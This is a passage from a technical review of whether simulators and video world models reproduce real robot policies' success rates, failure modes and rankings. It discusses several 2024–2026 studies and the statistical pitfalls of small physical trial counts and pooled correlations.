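| RT-1, fully trained | 85% | 90% | 41% |
| RT-1-X | 76% | 49% | 38% |
| Octo-Base | 29% | 1% | 2% |
| RT-1, earliest | 13% | 2% | 4% |

For these five policies, the correlation r is 0.95 with SAPIEN and 0.97 with Isaac Sim. Li and colleagues concluded that the choice of engine is not critical, which is fair for comparing policies, but the choice is critical for estimating a failure probability. The fully trained RT-1 fails 15% of the time in reality, 10% in SAPIEN and 59% in Isaac Sim, so Isaac Sim is off by 44 percentage points despite its slightly higher correlation.

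These tasks mostly involved rigid objects, and physical detail may matter more for soft ones. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), simplified physics made a rope slip before the robot had routed it and stopped a toy's limbs from fitting into a box. Using one stiffness value for the whole rope, instead of values fitted to each part, raised MMRV from 0.174 to 0.248.

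Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) changed the objects and the scene together in *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*. They built two simulations of the same two-armed robot station, one with carefully measured objects and estimated weights and friction, and the other following a common open-source method, with sizes judged by eye and default physics settings. Two policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, attempted five tasks in both simulations, and an outside company ran 200 matching trials on the real robot.

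The scores were more accurate in the careful version, with an average error of 7.0 percentage points compared with 17.5 in the other. They give credit for partly completed tasks, so they are not success rates. The recipe's simplified collision shapes probably contributed to the larger error, because they filled in the hollows of the bowls that the robot had to stack. The study can't isolate that effect, because geometry, size, physics and background all changed at once. Verma and colleagues work for the company whose method did better, and they built the weaker version themselves.

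There was no sign that the better reconstruction improved the policy ranking. In the real trials, the two policies clearly differed on only two of the five tasks, and both simulations ranked them correctly on the same one of those tasks and incorrectly on the other. The correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.90, but with ten policy-task pairs the increase could be due to chance.

Block stacking was the only task on which both simulations ranked the policies incorrectly. MolmoAct2 scored zero in 13 of 20 real attempts but in none of the simulated ones, so both simulations ranked it above π0.5. Verma and colleagues suspect that the simulated arm, which was identical in the two versions, caused the error. An error in the arm's controls can apparently favour one policy over another, and better simulated objects would not remove it.

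### Three simulators with the same five policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) varied the simulator by comparing SIMPLER with two newer benchmarks, VLA-Arena (which runs on MuJoCo) and REALM (Isaac Sim). Five policies (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7) attempted nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up, rotating and opening things, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. SIMPLER lacked the two rotation tasks.

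The researchers disturbed the tasks in four ways. They changed the lighting or image quality, moved the objects, reworded the instruction, or gave the robot objects it had not been trained on. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings of the five policies.

| Disturbance | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Object positions | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
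| Wording | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| New objects | 0.50 | not tested | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

SIMPLER came last, and would still be last if the averages included only the three disturbances that all the simulators support. Its average r was 0.40, far below the 0.924 reported in 2024. The earlier figure was not necessarily wrong, because the robot, policies and tasks were all different. But developers should not assume that a simulator's published correlation will hold for new policies.

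The gap between REALM and VLA-Arena is less convincing. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed and no better than chance when the appearance changed. With five policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation by 0.1, and each real success rate comes from only five rollouts per task, so chance could have changed several of these figures. The two simulators were equally useful for picking the best policy, since both put π0.5 first under every disturbance, and it came first on the robot under three of the four.

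The study reports policy rankings and correlations but not the success rates, so it provides no evidence on whether any of the three simulators estimates failure probabilities accurately.

### Which disturbances hurt most

The same study also asked whether simulated policies have the same weaknesses as real ones. For each policy, it took the highest and lowest success rates across the disturbances and defined

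sensitivity to a disturbance = (highest rate − rate under that disturbance) / (highest rate − lowest rate)

For each policy, the least harmful disturbance scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. The scores below are averages over the five policies.

| Disturbance | Real robot | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Wording | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
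| Object positions | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| New objects | 1.00 | 0.30 | not tested | 1.00 |

On the real robot, new objects reduced every policy's performance more than any other disturbance. REALM reproduced this result, but in VLA-Arena, moving the objects reduced every policy's performance the most. A team relying on VLA-Arena might therefore work on the wrong weakness.

*A Practical Recipe* argues that simulators which reproduce these weaknesses also rank policies better. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is a trend across three simulators.

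Sensitivity also doesn't measure how often a policy fails, because the formula removes the overall level of success. Suppose a policy's real success rates under four disturbances are 95, 93, 90 and 85%, and its simulated rates are 60, 52, 40 and 20%. Both sets give sensitivities of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The agreement is perfect, even though the policy fails at most 15% of the time in reality and at least 40% of the time in simulation. Like Pearson r, the measure doesn't change if a policy's scores are all multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by the same amount.

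### Swapping the object and retraining the policies

Differences between simulators might come from slightly different tasks rather than from the simulators themselves. To check, the researchers replaced the banana in a REALM task, where the robot puts it in a box, with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot or a cucumber. They briefly trained the policies further on each new object. The success rates changed, but the five policies ranked in the same order every time.

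They concluded that the realism of the simulator matters more for ranking than the exact object. One task is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially as all six objects are long and thin and probably call for similar grasps. A mug or a plate would have been a harder test. The result is still a clear example of a change that shifts failure rates without reordering the policies.

Retraining had a larger effect on the ranking. The researchers collected a small number of demonstrations in REALM, trained all five policies on them, and compared the new simulated results with the real ones. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015, and the average error in the sensitivities fell from 0.110 to 0.041. Some policies became worse at some tasks, including stacking a cube, even though the overall simulated ranking moved closer to the real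 one. The researchers therefore describe the retraining as a way to calibrate the simulator and treat any gain in performance as a side effect.

Retraining the policies on five demonstrations per task improved several measures, and ten gave the best results. With twenty, the order of the policies was still reasonable, but the match in sensitivities was worse than with no retraining, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks and responded less to changes such as a reworded instruction. Ten could be identified as the best choice only by comparison with the real trials, so a team without such trials would not know how many demonstrations to use.

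Jain and colleagues found something similar in POLARIS. Training on other tasks in the test scenes gave slightly better correlations than training on the test tasks themselves, perhaps because policies trained on the test tasks quickly overfitted to them.

### The same simulator under different conditions

Even in an unchanged simulator, a policy's success rate depends on test conditions that benchmarks seldom vary. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) varied three of these: the object's starting position, the text of the instruction, and the number of actions a policy carries out before it looks at the scene again. Their results are evidence about whether a success rate or policy ranking measured under one set of conditions holds under another. They do not measure agreement with reality, because apart from a small side check, the experiments were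 entirely in simulation, mainly on LIBERO.

LIBERO's object-picking tasks cover a very narrow range of starting positions for the target object. Each task has 50 standard starting states, but in six of the ten tasks the target is in exactly the same place in all 50. In the other four, its starting position varies by at most 1.9 cm. In the training demonstrations, the target starts within half a centimetre of the same positions.

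Ide and colleagues moved the target by 4 to 12 cm. To avoid positions where the task might be impossible, they kept only those where another policy, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time. They ran each policy with its default number of actions between observations (30 for X-VLA and 50 for the rest) and again with 10.

| Policy | Standard starts, default | Shifted starts, default | Standard starts, ten actions | Shifted starts, ten actions |
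|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.7% | 40.2% | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| X-VLA | 99.0% | 22.3% | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.2% | 16.4% | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| SmolVLA | 74.8% | 13.3% | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| π0 | 70.5% | 8.6% | 87.3% | 12.9% |

With ten actions, π0.5 and X-VLA both succeed about 98% of the time on the standard starts, but on the shifted starts π0.5 succeeds 89.5% of the time and X-VLA 22.1%. With the default settings, X-VLA leads π0.5 by 13 points on the standard starts and trails it by 18 on the shifted ones. The 67-point gap at ten actions also appeared on a second set of shifted positions, so it does not depend on the particular positions chosen.

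Unfamiliar positions can greatly increase the failure probability even if they are uncommon. If one attempt in ten began from a shifted position, then with ten actions, π0.5 would fail in 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 2.7% of attempts, and X-VLA in 0.9 × 2.2% + 0.1 × 77.9% = 9.8%. In the standard test, both fail in about 2% of attempts. Failure rates in a real kitchen would depend on where people leave things, and could be higher because the selection excluded positions that were difficult for VLA-JEPA.

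Further training can widen this gap without changing the benchmark score. On one task, Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 on 200 demonstrations from a scripted controller. Its success rate stayed at 100% on the standard starts but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% on the shifted starts. Training on LIBERO's own human demonstrations caused a much smaller loss, averaging 6.6 points over ten tasks.

The wording experiments began with a flaw in LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark, which varies LIBERO's scenes. For 85% of its variants, LIBERO-Plus adds technical settings to the end of the instruction, so a policy might be told to pick up the soup "followed by view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text raised success on the object tasks from 7.3% to 59.0% for SmolVLA-LP but only from 43.9% to 46.7% for π0, so π0 went from leading by 36.5 points to trailing by 12.4.

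Adding two harmless words, such as "instead presumably", to LIBERO's ordinary instructions cut SmolVLA-LP's success from 87.4% to 11.4%. When Ide and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene, it completed that task 86% of the time. The model could evidently follow instructions in these settings, but it usually failed when they contained extra words. People speaking to a robot in a kitchen would often add such words.

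Varying the number of actions between observations changed policies' success rates more often than their ranking. Changing the number from the default to ten raised success for five of six policies on all four sets of LIBERO tasks, by 3 to 24 points. It clearly reversed only two of 60 comparisons between policies, both involving X-VLA. More extreme settings sometimes had larger effects. On LIBERO's longest tasks, X-VLA beat π0.5 by 9 points with the default settings but trailed it by 36 when both policies received a new observation after every five actions. On a simulated WidowX arm, X-VLA's success rate rose from 0% with five actions between observations to 94% with thirty.

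A small side check compared SIMPLER results with published real-robot rankings for five trained policies. Rankings from the shifted starts matched the real ones about as well as rankings from the standard starts did. Harder tests can expose weaknesses, but there is no evidence yet that they predict the real ranking better than standard tests do.

### Changes that affect all policies and changes that affect only some

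A change that affects all policies equally leaves their order intact. To measure how far each of their three changes departed from this, Ide and colleagues subtracted the single shift that best fitted all the policies and recorded the largest remaining deviation. On the object tasks, this deviation was 33.5 points for moving the target with ten actions between observations, 25.7 for removing the extra text, and 12.4 for changing the number of actions to ten, so none of the changes affected all policies equally. Without the two SmolVLA policies, however, the deviation for removing the extra text fell to 1.6 points, so the extra text mainly distorted comparisons involving those two.

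In SIMPLER, adding the photographic background to the uncorrected scene raised the success of all three policies at both opening and closing drawers, by 4 to 22 points. Matching the arm's colours as well as the drawer's had a less uniform effect. At closing drawers, it raised the success of the fully trained RT-1 by 15 points and lowered that of RT-1-X by 7.

A policy ranking can also hold when a change of simulator affects the policies very unequally. Moving from SAPIEN to Isaac Sim lowered the fully trained RT-1's score on the can task by 49 points and RT-1-X's by only 11, while the two weakest policies already scored near zero and could barely drop. The gaps between the better policies shrank to a few points, but these policies stayed well ahead of the weak ones, which kept the correlation high.

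On this evidence, changing the weight of a can, the friction of a drawer, the choice of vegetable or the physics engine mostly changes policies' success rates rather than their ranking. The colour of the arm, errors in its control, extra words in the instructions and unfamiliar object positions affect some policies much more than others, so they can change the ranking. How much a policy is affected seems to depend largely on what it learned to rely on in training. Policies with similar training are likely to respond alike, so comparing two versions of one policy in simulation is more reliable than comparing unrelated policies.

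A developer can look for selective effects without a robot by repeating a comparison under several appearances, wordings and starting positions. If one policy leads under all of them, its lead deserves more trust. The range of success rates is much less informative, because the real rate may lie outside it. Li and colleagues ran drawer-opening trials with seven versions of the simulated images. The fully trained RT-1 succeeded in 41 to 70% of the simulated trials, depending on the version, and in 81% of the trials on the robot. The other two policies also did better on the robot than in any of the seven versions.

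## Whether simulated failures match real ones

A simulator can predict a policy's failure rate correctly but still be wrong about which attempts fail, how they fail or under what conditions. These errors matter when people use simulated failures to decide what to fix or where a robot can safely work.

### Which attempts fail

A policy might try to put a mug in a bin from 100 starting layouts, attempting each layout once in simulation and once on the robot.

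| | Fails on the robot | Succeeds on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 4 | 16 |
| Succeeds in simulation | 16 | 64 |

The failure rate is 20% in both settings, but the simulator reproduces only 4 of the 20 real failures. The other 16 are false clearances, which make up 20% of the 80 simulated passes, so a layout that passes in simulation is as likely to fail in reality as one that fails in simulation.

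If b is the number of false clearances, c is the number of cases that fail only in simulation, and N is the total, then

simulated failure rate − real failure rate = (c − b)/N

The two rates agree whenever b equals c, however large both are. DreamTrue's 23 wrong outcomes nearly cancelled in this way, and Li and colleagues report a best-fit line for it of 1.032 × true success − 0.009, which is close to the line of equality.

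Simulated and real failures can overlap little even when the simulator is accurate. If the policy failed at random in 20% of attempts, whatever the layout, two runs on the same robot would disagree in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, the same share as in the table. Repeating the physical trials would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

Simulated and real failures can also overlap substantially. *WALL-SS* (2026) ran the same policy in a video model and on a physical robot from matched starting states. The outcomes matched in 527 of 600 pairs. The robot failed in 332 pairs, and the video model showed 45 of these as successes. In the other 28 mismatched pairs, the robot succeeded but the video model showed a failure.

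| | Failed on the robot | Succeeded on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in the video model | 287 | 28 |
| Succeeded in the video model | 45 | 240 |

The failure rates are close, at 55% on the robot and 53% in the video model. A pass in the video model lowers the chance of a real failure from 55% to 16%. In Hickok's trials with the SO-101 arm, 45% of simulated passes were followed by failures on the real robot.

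*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) compared a video model with 20 real rollouts on each of six tasks. It warns that success rates can be similar even when the simulated and real outcomes differ for individual starting conditions. The video model produced both false successes and false failures on tasks with a lot of contact.

Some simulated failures come from defects in the simulated video rather than from the policy. In an example from *RoboWorld* (2026), a policy picks up the correct object, which then vanishes from the video. A judge who can only answer pass or fail would count this as a policy failure. To account for this, *RoboWorld* uses a language model to check the wrist camera's view for such defects and to score progress from 0 to 5 in the fixed cameras' views.

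### False clearance in a smart home

The most direct test of false clearance comes from home automation. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, studied software agents that control household devices such as lights. They define

false clearance risk = P(fails in reality | passes in simulation)

In the mug table, the false clearance risk is 16/80, or 20%. This needs to be compared with the overall failure rate, because a policy that rarely fails will have a low false clearance risk even if the simulator is useless.

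In the main calibration trials, all 240 attempts to switch a light passed in a simulator called SimuHome. Zhan and colleagues repeated the attempts with physical lights and a camera, and applied four definitions of success.

| Definition of success | False clearances among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| The change is complete when the command returns | 240 (100%) |
| The home's software reports the new state after a short, fixed delay | 20 (8%) |
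| The camera sees the new state after a short, fixed delay | 42 (18%) |
| The light eventually settles in the new state | 0 (0%) |

The risk ranges from 0 to 100% for the same attempts, depending on what counts as success and when someone checks. A similar problem could arise with a robot if a mug is in the bin when the gripper opens but tips out a second later. This is presumably why Hickok's rule requires the mug to stay in the bin for five seconds.

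Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict false clearances. They used the calibration trials to estimate the risk for each combination of conditions as (k + ½)/(n + 1), where k is the number of false clearances among n passes. They then tested these estimates on a new task, in which opening a door switches on a lamp. In this test, the passes came from real home-automation software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome, and the failures came from a physical door sensor and lamp.

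The estimates were more accurate than a simpler baseline in all 11 sessions. But in the second round of eight sessions, where curtains controlled the light, a plain record of each device's past delays was more accurate in seven. A history of physical measurements may be the best predictor while conditions stay the same.

A second simulator didn't help, because it agreed with SimuHome on every case that both could evaluate, including the false clearances. Agreement between two robot simulators could be equally uninformative if both make the same simplification, such as an object that never slips. The study involved no robots, and its percentages do not carry over to them. Even at two other sites with different devices, the team found no false clearances among the cases it could judge.

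### Kinds and stages of failure

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven video models reproduce how a policy fails. The models were Ctrl-World, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, BWM, DreamDojo, GE-Sim 2.0, A2World and DW05. The largest comparison used the RoboTwin simulator as the reference, with five policies, 20 two-armed tasks and 50 rollouts for each pairing. A smaller one used ten tasks from LIBERO, also a simulator, and the smallest used a physical humanoid. In each comparison, the policy started from the same image in the video model as in the reference and then responded to the generated images.

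Two experts sorted the failures into two types. A planning failure means that the robot chose the wrong object or did things in the wrong order. An execution failure means that it tried the right thing and did it badly, for example by dropping the mug. If P and E are the shares of all rollouts that end in planning and execution failures in the reference, and P′ and E′ are the shares in the video model, then

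type-frequency error = ½(|P′ − P| + |E′ − E|)

On RoboTwin, the average error ranged from 15.9 percentage points for DW05 to 33.5 for Cosmos-Predict-2.5. A second run of the policies in RoboTwin itself differed from the first by only 6.1 points, so chance accounts for little of the error.

The measure combines errors in the mix of failure types with errors in the total failure rate. If each type occurs in 10% of real rollouts and 30% of the video model's, the error is 20 points even though the mix is exactly right. The error is also 20 points if the two types occur in 30% and 10% of real rollouts but 10% and 30% of the video model's, even though the total failure rate is exactly right. Some of the 15.9 to 33.5 points must therefore come from errors in the total failure rate.

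The team also divided each task into stages and recorded where the first decisive failure occurred. The table shows the results for the FastWAM policy on one task, arranging three blocks by size.

| Stage of failure | RoboTwin | DW05 | DreamDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a block | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Grasping the small block | 66% | 20% | 6% |
| Placing a block | 16% | 24% | 46% |
| Other stages | 4% | 30% | 12% |
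| Total | 88% | 86% | 76% |

DW05 almost exactly matches the total number of real failures, but shows fewer than a third as many at grasping the small block. A developer using DreamDojo would work on placing blocks, even though the policy's main problem is picking up the small one.

For each task, Zhang and colleagues also calculated how closely differences between the five policies in the video model followed those in RoboTwin. They did this for overall success, each type of failure and each stage. The table gives the average Pearson correlations.

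| Video model | Success rate | Failure type | Failure stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| A2World | 0.04 | 0.13 | -0.06 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | -0.08 | 0.02 | -0.05 |
| DreamDojo | -0.31 | -0.10 | -0.12 |
| RoboTwin run again | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

DW05 tracks success rates best, but like the other six, it gives almost no information about which policies tend to fail at which stage.

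The success-rate correlations are much lower than those in most studies of video models. One reason may be that the team calculated them within each task instead of pooling easy and hard tasks. The policies also received images from only one camera. The team trained every video model for another 60,000 steps on expert data, which probably contained few failures. Models trained on more failures might have done better.

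### Conditions that turn success into failure

In a third test, Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes that make a policy fail. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps, ran ten rollouts at each step, and identified neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They chose 60 such pairs in RoboTwin, measured their success rates again with new rollouts, and ran the same policies on them in the video models.

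In one pair, a robot had to adjust a bottle. Turning the bottle another 20 degrees reduced the policy's success rate in RoboTwin from 100% to zero. The success rate rose in four video models, stayed the same in one, and fell by only 20 percentage points in the other two.

Across all 60 pairs and seven models, 400 of 420 responses (95.2%) understated the size of the change. The average error ranged from 46 to 72 points, depending on the model and whether the object moved, turned or changed size. A team relying on these models could easily conclude that its policy tolerates changes that make it fail.

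The 95.2% figure overstates how insensitive the models are, because of how the team chose the pairs. Two separate measurements in RoboTwin differed by at most 2 points on average, which suggests that most pairs went from nearly certain success to nearly certain failure. When the change is 100 points, a video model can only match or understate it. A model could also correctly show an equally sharp drop but place it one step (4 centimetres) further along, and it would still count as understating the change.

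On LIBERO, the models often overestimated failure rates. Turning a book by ten degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 70%, but three video models showed it failing every time at both angles. In another task, three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18, 36 and 26% of LIBERO rollouts, compared with 98 to 100% in DreamDojo. The models predicted the correct direction of change for at most 17.5% of pairs, partly because predicting no change counts as an error.

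### Results on a physical humanoid

All the results above from Zhang and colleagues compare video models with simulators. Their physical trials tested a Unitree G1 humanoid on two tasks, sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and putting clothes in a basket. Four versions of a policy made 50 attempts at each task, and their success rates ranged from 28 to 78%.

For the six video models tested, the average error in the frequency of each failure type ranged from 9.2 percentage points for GE-Sim to 23.6 for Cosmos-Predict-2.5. These errors are lower than on RoboTwin, but the team did not repeat the physical trials, so it is unclear how much of the error is due to chance. If a type of failure really occurs in 30% of attempts, two independent sets of 50 attempts would differ by about 7 points on average. The best models may therefore be nearly as accurate as this test can show.

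The correlations between policies varied widely between the two tasks. For A2World, the correlation for failure type was 0.51 on the sweeping task and -0.21 on the clothes task. These figures are unreliable because each task had only four versions of the policy. Zhang and colleagues did not look for the points where small changes make the physical humanoid fail, so there is no physical result to compare with the 95.2%.

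### Why video models show success after a failed action

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model predicts failure when an action is wrong. They took successful demonstrations and altered the commands partway through, for example by loosening the grip or opening the gripper early. They ran the altered commands to see which failed, and gave the same commands to the model.

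One of the models, Cosmos Policy, predicts a value that should be higher when the task is going to succeed. The value averaged 0.601 for 484 altered sequences that failed in LIBERO and 0.603 for the original, successful sequences, so the model barely distinguished them. Xu and colleagues also tested the video model Ctrl-World on a physical Franka arm moving a cup. After they adapted it to the scene using successful demonstrations, 65 of its 71 predictions for failed sequences looked more like success.

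The likely cause is again that the training data has too few failed grasps. *WALL-SS* explains that a model trained on such data can learn that closing the gripper is enough to lift the object.

Xu and colleagues describe a related problem that can arise even if the recordings include failures. Suppose that the data contain only one action a = π(x) for each situation x. For any predictor f(x, a), another predictor

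h(x) = f(x, π(x))

ignores the action and fits the data equally well. Training therefore gives the model no reason to learn what a different action would do. This does not prove that real models ignore actions, since they can also learn from similar situations.

Recording both a successful and a failed action from the same situation removes this shortcut. A predictor that ignores actions must give the same probability of success, p, to both. Its total loss on the pair is −log p − log(1 − p), which is at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero.

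To repair the video model, Xu and colleagues trained it further on 90 altered sequences that had failed on the arm, 24 altered sequences that had succeeded and 31 ordinary successes. They trained a comparison model for the same number of steps on only the ordinary successes. In two tests with 15 new failed sequences each, the comparison model made success-like predictions for 27 of 30 sequences (90%), and the repaired model for 10 (33%). A second repaired model did so for 12.

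To classify the predictions, they used a frozen image encoder, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, and calculated

s = distance to the recorded failure − distance to the recorded success

A prediction counts as success-like if s is above zero, meaning its last image is closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. The score does not measure whether the video shows a completed task, and a blurred image that resembles neither outcome is still classed as one or the other. The method also requires physical recordings of both outcomes, so it cannot score a new policy in advance.

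Fewer videos counted as successes by human judgement than by the distance score. For the 15 failed sequences in the first test, at least two of the three raters saw success in 8 of the adapted model's videos, while 13 were successes by the distance score. For the repaired model, the raters saw no successes, while the distance score gave 6. The raters did not judge the comparison model, so the fall from 90% to 33% applies only to the distance score, but their judgements support the direction of the change.

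A model could also improve on this test by predicting failure more often. That doesn't seem to have happened on the physical arm, where the average score in the first test fell from 0.184 to -0.027 for failed sequences but only from 0.249 to 0.224 for successful ones. The results in LIBERO were more mixed. On one set of tasks, the share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell from 80% to 30%, but false alarms on successful sequences rose from 31% to 38%.

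The repair also depended on the kind of failure in the training data. In a matched comparison in LIBERO, training on 140 altered sequences produced an average difference of 0.124 between the values for success and failure, while training on 140 failures from a policy's own rollouts produced a difference of only 0.014. But the test failures were also altered sequences, which may have favoured the first method. Training on the cup task did not help with picking up a cube. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the repaired model ranks policies better or use it to estimate a policy's failure rate.

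*WALL-SS* collects similar pairs from a policy's real mistakes. After an error, the robot returns to roughly the state before it, and a person demonstrates the correct action. *Rollback* (2026) reports avoiding false successes on one task. It replayed the actions from eight failed real attempts five times each in a video model updated alongside the policy, and the automatic judge accepted none of the 40 videos. But the test included no successful attempts, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored just as well.

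The bias towards success may differ from the excessive failures that Zhang and colleagues found in LIBERO because of how the tests were run. Xu and colleagues gave the model a fixed sequence of commands, whereas in LIBERO the policy responded to the generated images. A video model may wrongly show a grasp succeeding when the commands are fixed, yet produce images so unfamiliar that a policy responding to them never reaches the object.

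### Whether choosing a policy requires realistic failures

Whether simulated failures match real ones may not matter to a developer who only wants to know which policy is best. The ranking depends only on success rates, and a simulator can get those right even if policies fail on different layouts in simulation than in reality. Quevedo and colleagues report that their video model preserved the relative rankings of policies even though realistic contact with objects remained difficult.

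In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise aim mainly for agreement on policy rankings, although they also want a video model to preserve the policies' risk profile. They had people rate generated rollouts from 0 to 3. A flawed video with the correct outcome scores 2, and a convincing one with the wrong outcome scores 1. A rollout that correctly ends in failure can therefore score 2 even if it fails for the wrong reason.

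Some evidence suggests that simulators with more realistic failures also rank policies better. *A Practical Recipe* found this trend among three physics simulators. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the seven video models rank in almost the same order by success-rate correlation as by failure-type correlation, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the two types of failure add up to nearly the whole failure rate.

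The link does not hold for every aspect of failure. DW05 tracked success rates best, but on average across moved, turned and resized objects, it was the worst of the seven at predicting which of two nearby conditions would cause more failures.

The reply is most convincing when the candidates fail in similar ways. Suppose policy A drops the mug in 30% of real attempts and policy B picks up the wrong object in 20%. If a video model shows half of all drops as successes, A appears to fail in 15% of attempts and B in 20%, so the developer chooses A, the worse policy. If both policies failed only by dropping the mug, the same error would halve both failure rates and leave the order unchanged.

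The same video model could also mislead a developer who is deciding whether to approve a single policy. A policy that drops the mug in 5% of real attempts would drop it in only 2.5% of simulated ones, and would therefore meet the 3% limit in Kim's *ROBOGATE*.

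## What a small number of physical trials can establish

Most comparisons so far involve a handful of policies, often with no more than 50 physical rollouts per policy on each task, so some of the agreement and disagreement between simulation and reality is due to chance. Chance affects rankings and failure rates differently, and the methods for dealing with it require different things of a simulator.

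### How certain a ranking is

Five policies can be ordered in 120 ways, so if Hickok's simulated scores were unrelated to the real ones, they would match the order on the robot arm about once in 120 tries. The match is therefore good evidence that the simulator is informative. A match among fewer policies is weaker evidence. The three policies in *DREAM* have only six possible orders, so a random order would be right once in six tries on each task. The Pearson r of 0.98 on one task is also weaker evidence than it looks, because three policies with unrelated, normally distributed scores would produce an r at least that high about once in 16 tries.

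The ranking of policies on the physical robot may be partly luck. On Hickok's arm, π0.5 succeeded in 8 of 45 rollouts and MolmoAct2 in 7. The 95% interval for the difference between their success rates runs from about 13 points in MolmoAct2's favour to 18 points in π0.5's. If the true rates were 8/45 and 7/45, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 4,400 rollouts of each policy by the standard formula. Even distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 rollouts per policy, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

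In the trials on the arm, the language-model agent and Galaxea 0.5 did much better than the other three policies, but the results did not clearly separate the policies within either group. A random ranking would put these two policies on top one time in ten.

Hickok's 95% interval for MMRV, 0 to 0.169, came from 10,000 resamples. Each resample drew 45 rollouts at random from each policy's own 45, with repeats allowed, and MMRV was recalculated from the new success rates. MolmoAct2 overtakes π0.5 on the arm in about a third of resamples, but this adds little to MMRV because their real success rates stay close. Large values arise mainly when GR00T overtakes Galaxea in the simulator, where they had 25 and 30 successes. This happens in roughly one resample in nine. Their real success rates differ by 29 percentage points, so that swap alone raises MMRV to about 2 × 0.29/5 = 0.12. The interval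 covers only chance variation in the rollouts of these five policies, not how well the simulator would rank five others.

More simulated rollouts remove only part of the uncertainty. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* increased the number of simulated starting states to 200, which narrowed the intervals and made the correlations more stable, but the physical success rates were as uncertain as before. Choosing between simulators by their correlations is harder still and requires several hundred pairs of real and simulated trials, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands.

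*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that ranks policies only as far as the physical evidence allows. It tests every pair of policies while limiting the chance of any wrong ordering, here to 10%. Once it has decided a pair, it transfers that pair's share of the permitted error to the undecided pairs, and it concentrates further rollouts where they are likely to decide a pair. On seven policies from RoboArena, 5,106 evaluations were enough to identify the worst and second-worst policies. The other five had average progress scores between 0.403 and 0.459, and AnyRank left them unordered. RoboArena's own leaderboard method ordered all seven, but its order after 5,106 evaluations differed from its order after 2,450.

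AnyRank can use a simulator's ranking to decide which policies to run next. A wrong ranking may waste trials but cannot invalidate the result. The method needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than one that divides the permitted error equally among pairs of policies, but little of this saving came from simulation. On a towel-folding task, a video model whose results correlated with the real ones at 0.89 reduced the trials needed from 204 to 195.

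Scoring partial progress also saves trials, but only for ranking policies. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that progress scores separate policies sooner than pass-or-fail results do.

### Weak policies and pooled tasks

Including a weak policy can raise r, as policy D did for Simulator 1, and can hide a ranking that is mostly wrong. Suppose four good policies have real success rates of 82, 84, 86 and 88%, and simulated rates of 74, 70, 72 and 68%. The simulator ranks the worst of them first and the best last. Adding a barely trained policy that succeeds 5% of the time on the robot and 4% in simulation raises r from −0.8 to 0.99, although the order of the four good policies hasn't changed.

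| Measure | Four good policies | With the weak policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson r | -0.80 | 0.99 |
| Spearman | -0.80 | 0.10 |
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | 1 of 6 | 5 of 10 |
| MMRV | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Every measure improves, although the simulator is no better at choosing among the four good policies. Researchers can guard against this by also reporting the correlation without the weakest policies. In one AnyRank experiment, the correlation between a video model's scores and real scores was only 0.05 for the six best RoboArena policies, whose average real scores all lay between 0.35 and 0.46.

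Adding more policies of similar quality gives a steadier estimate of r, but the same r then guarantees less about the choice of policy. Viola shows that with K policies, a correlation usefully limits the worst possible loss only if 1 − r² is below 2.92/K, which requires an r above about 0.65 for five policies and 0.92 for twenty.

Pooling tasks can produce the same illusion, as Viola warned. Suppose three policies attempt an easy, a medium and a hard task.

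| Task | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90, 85, 80% | 80, 85, 90% |
| Medium | 55, 50, 45% | 45, 50, 55% |
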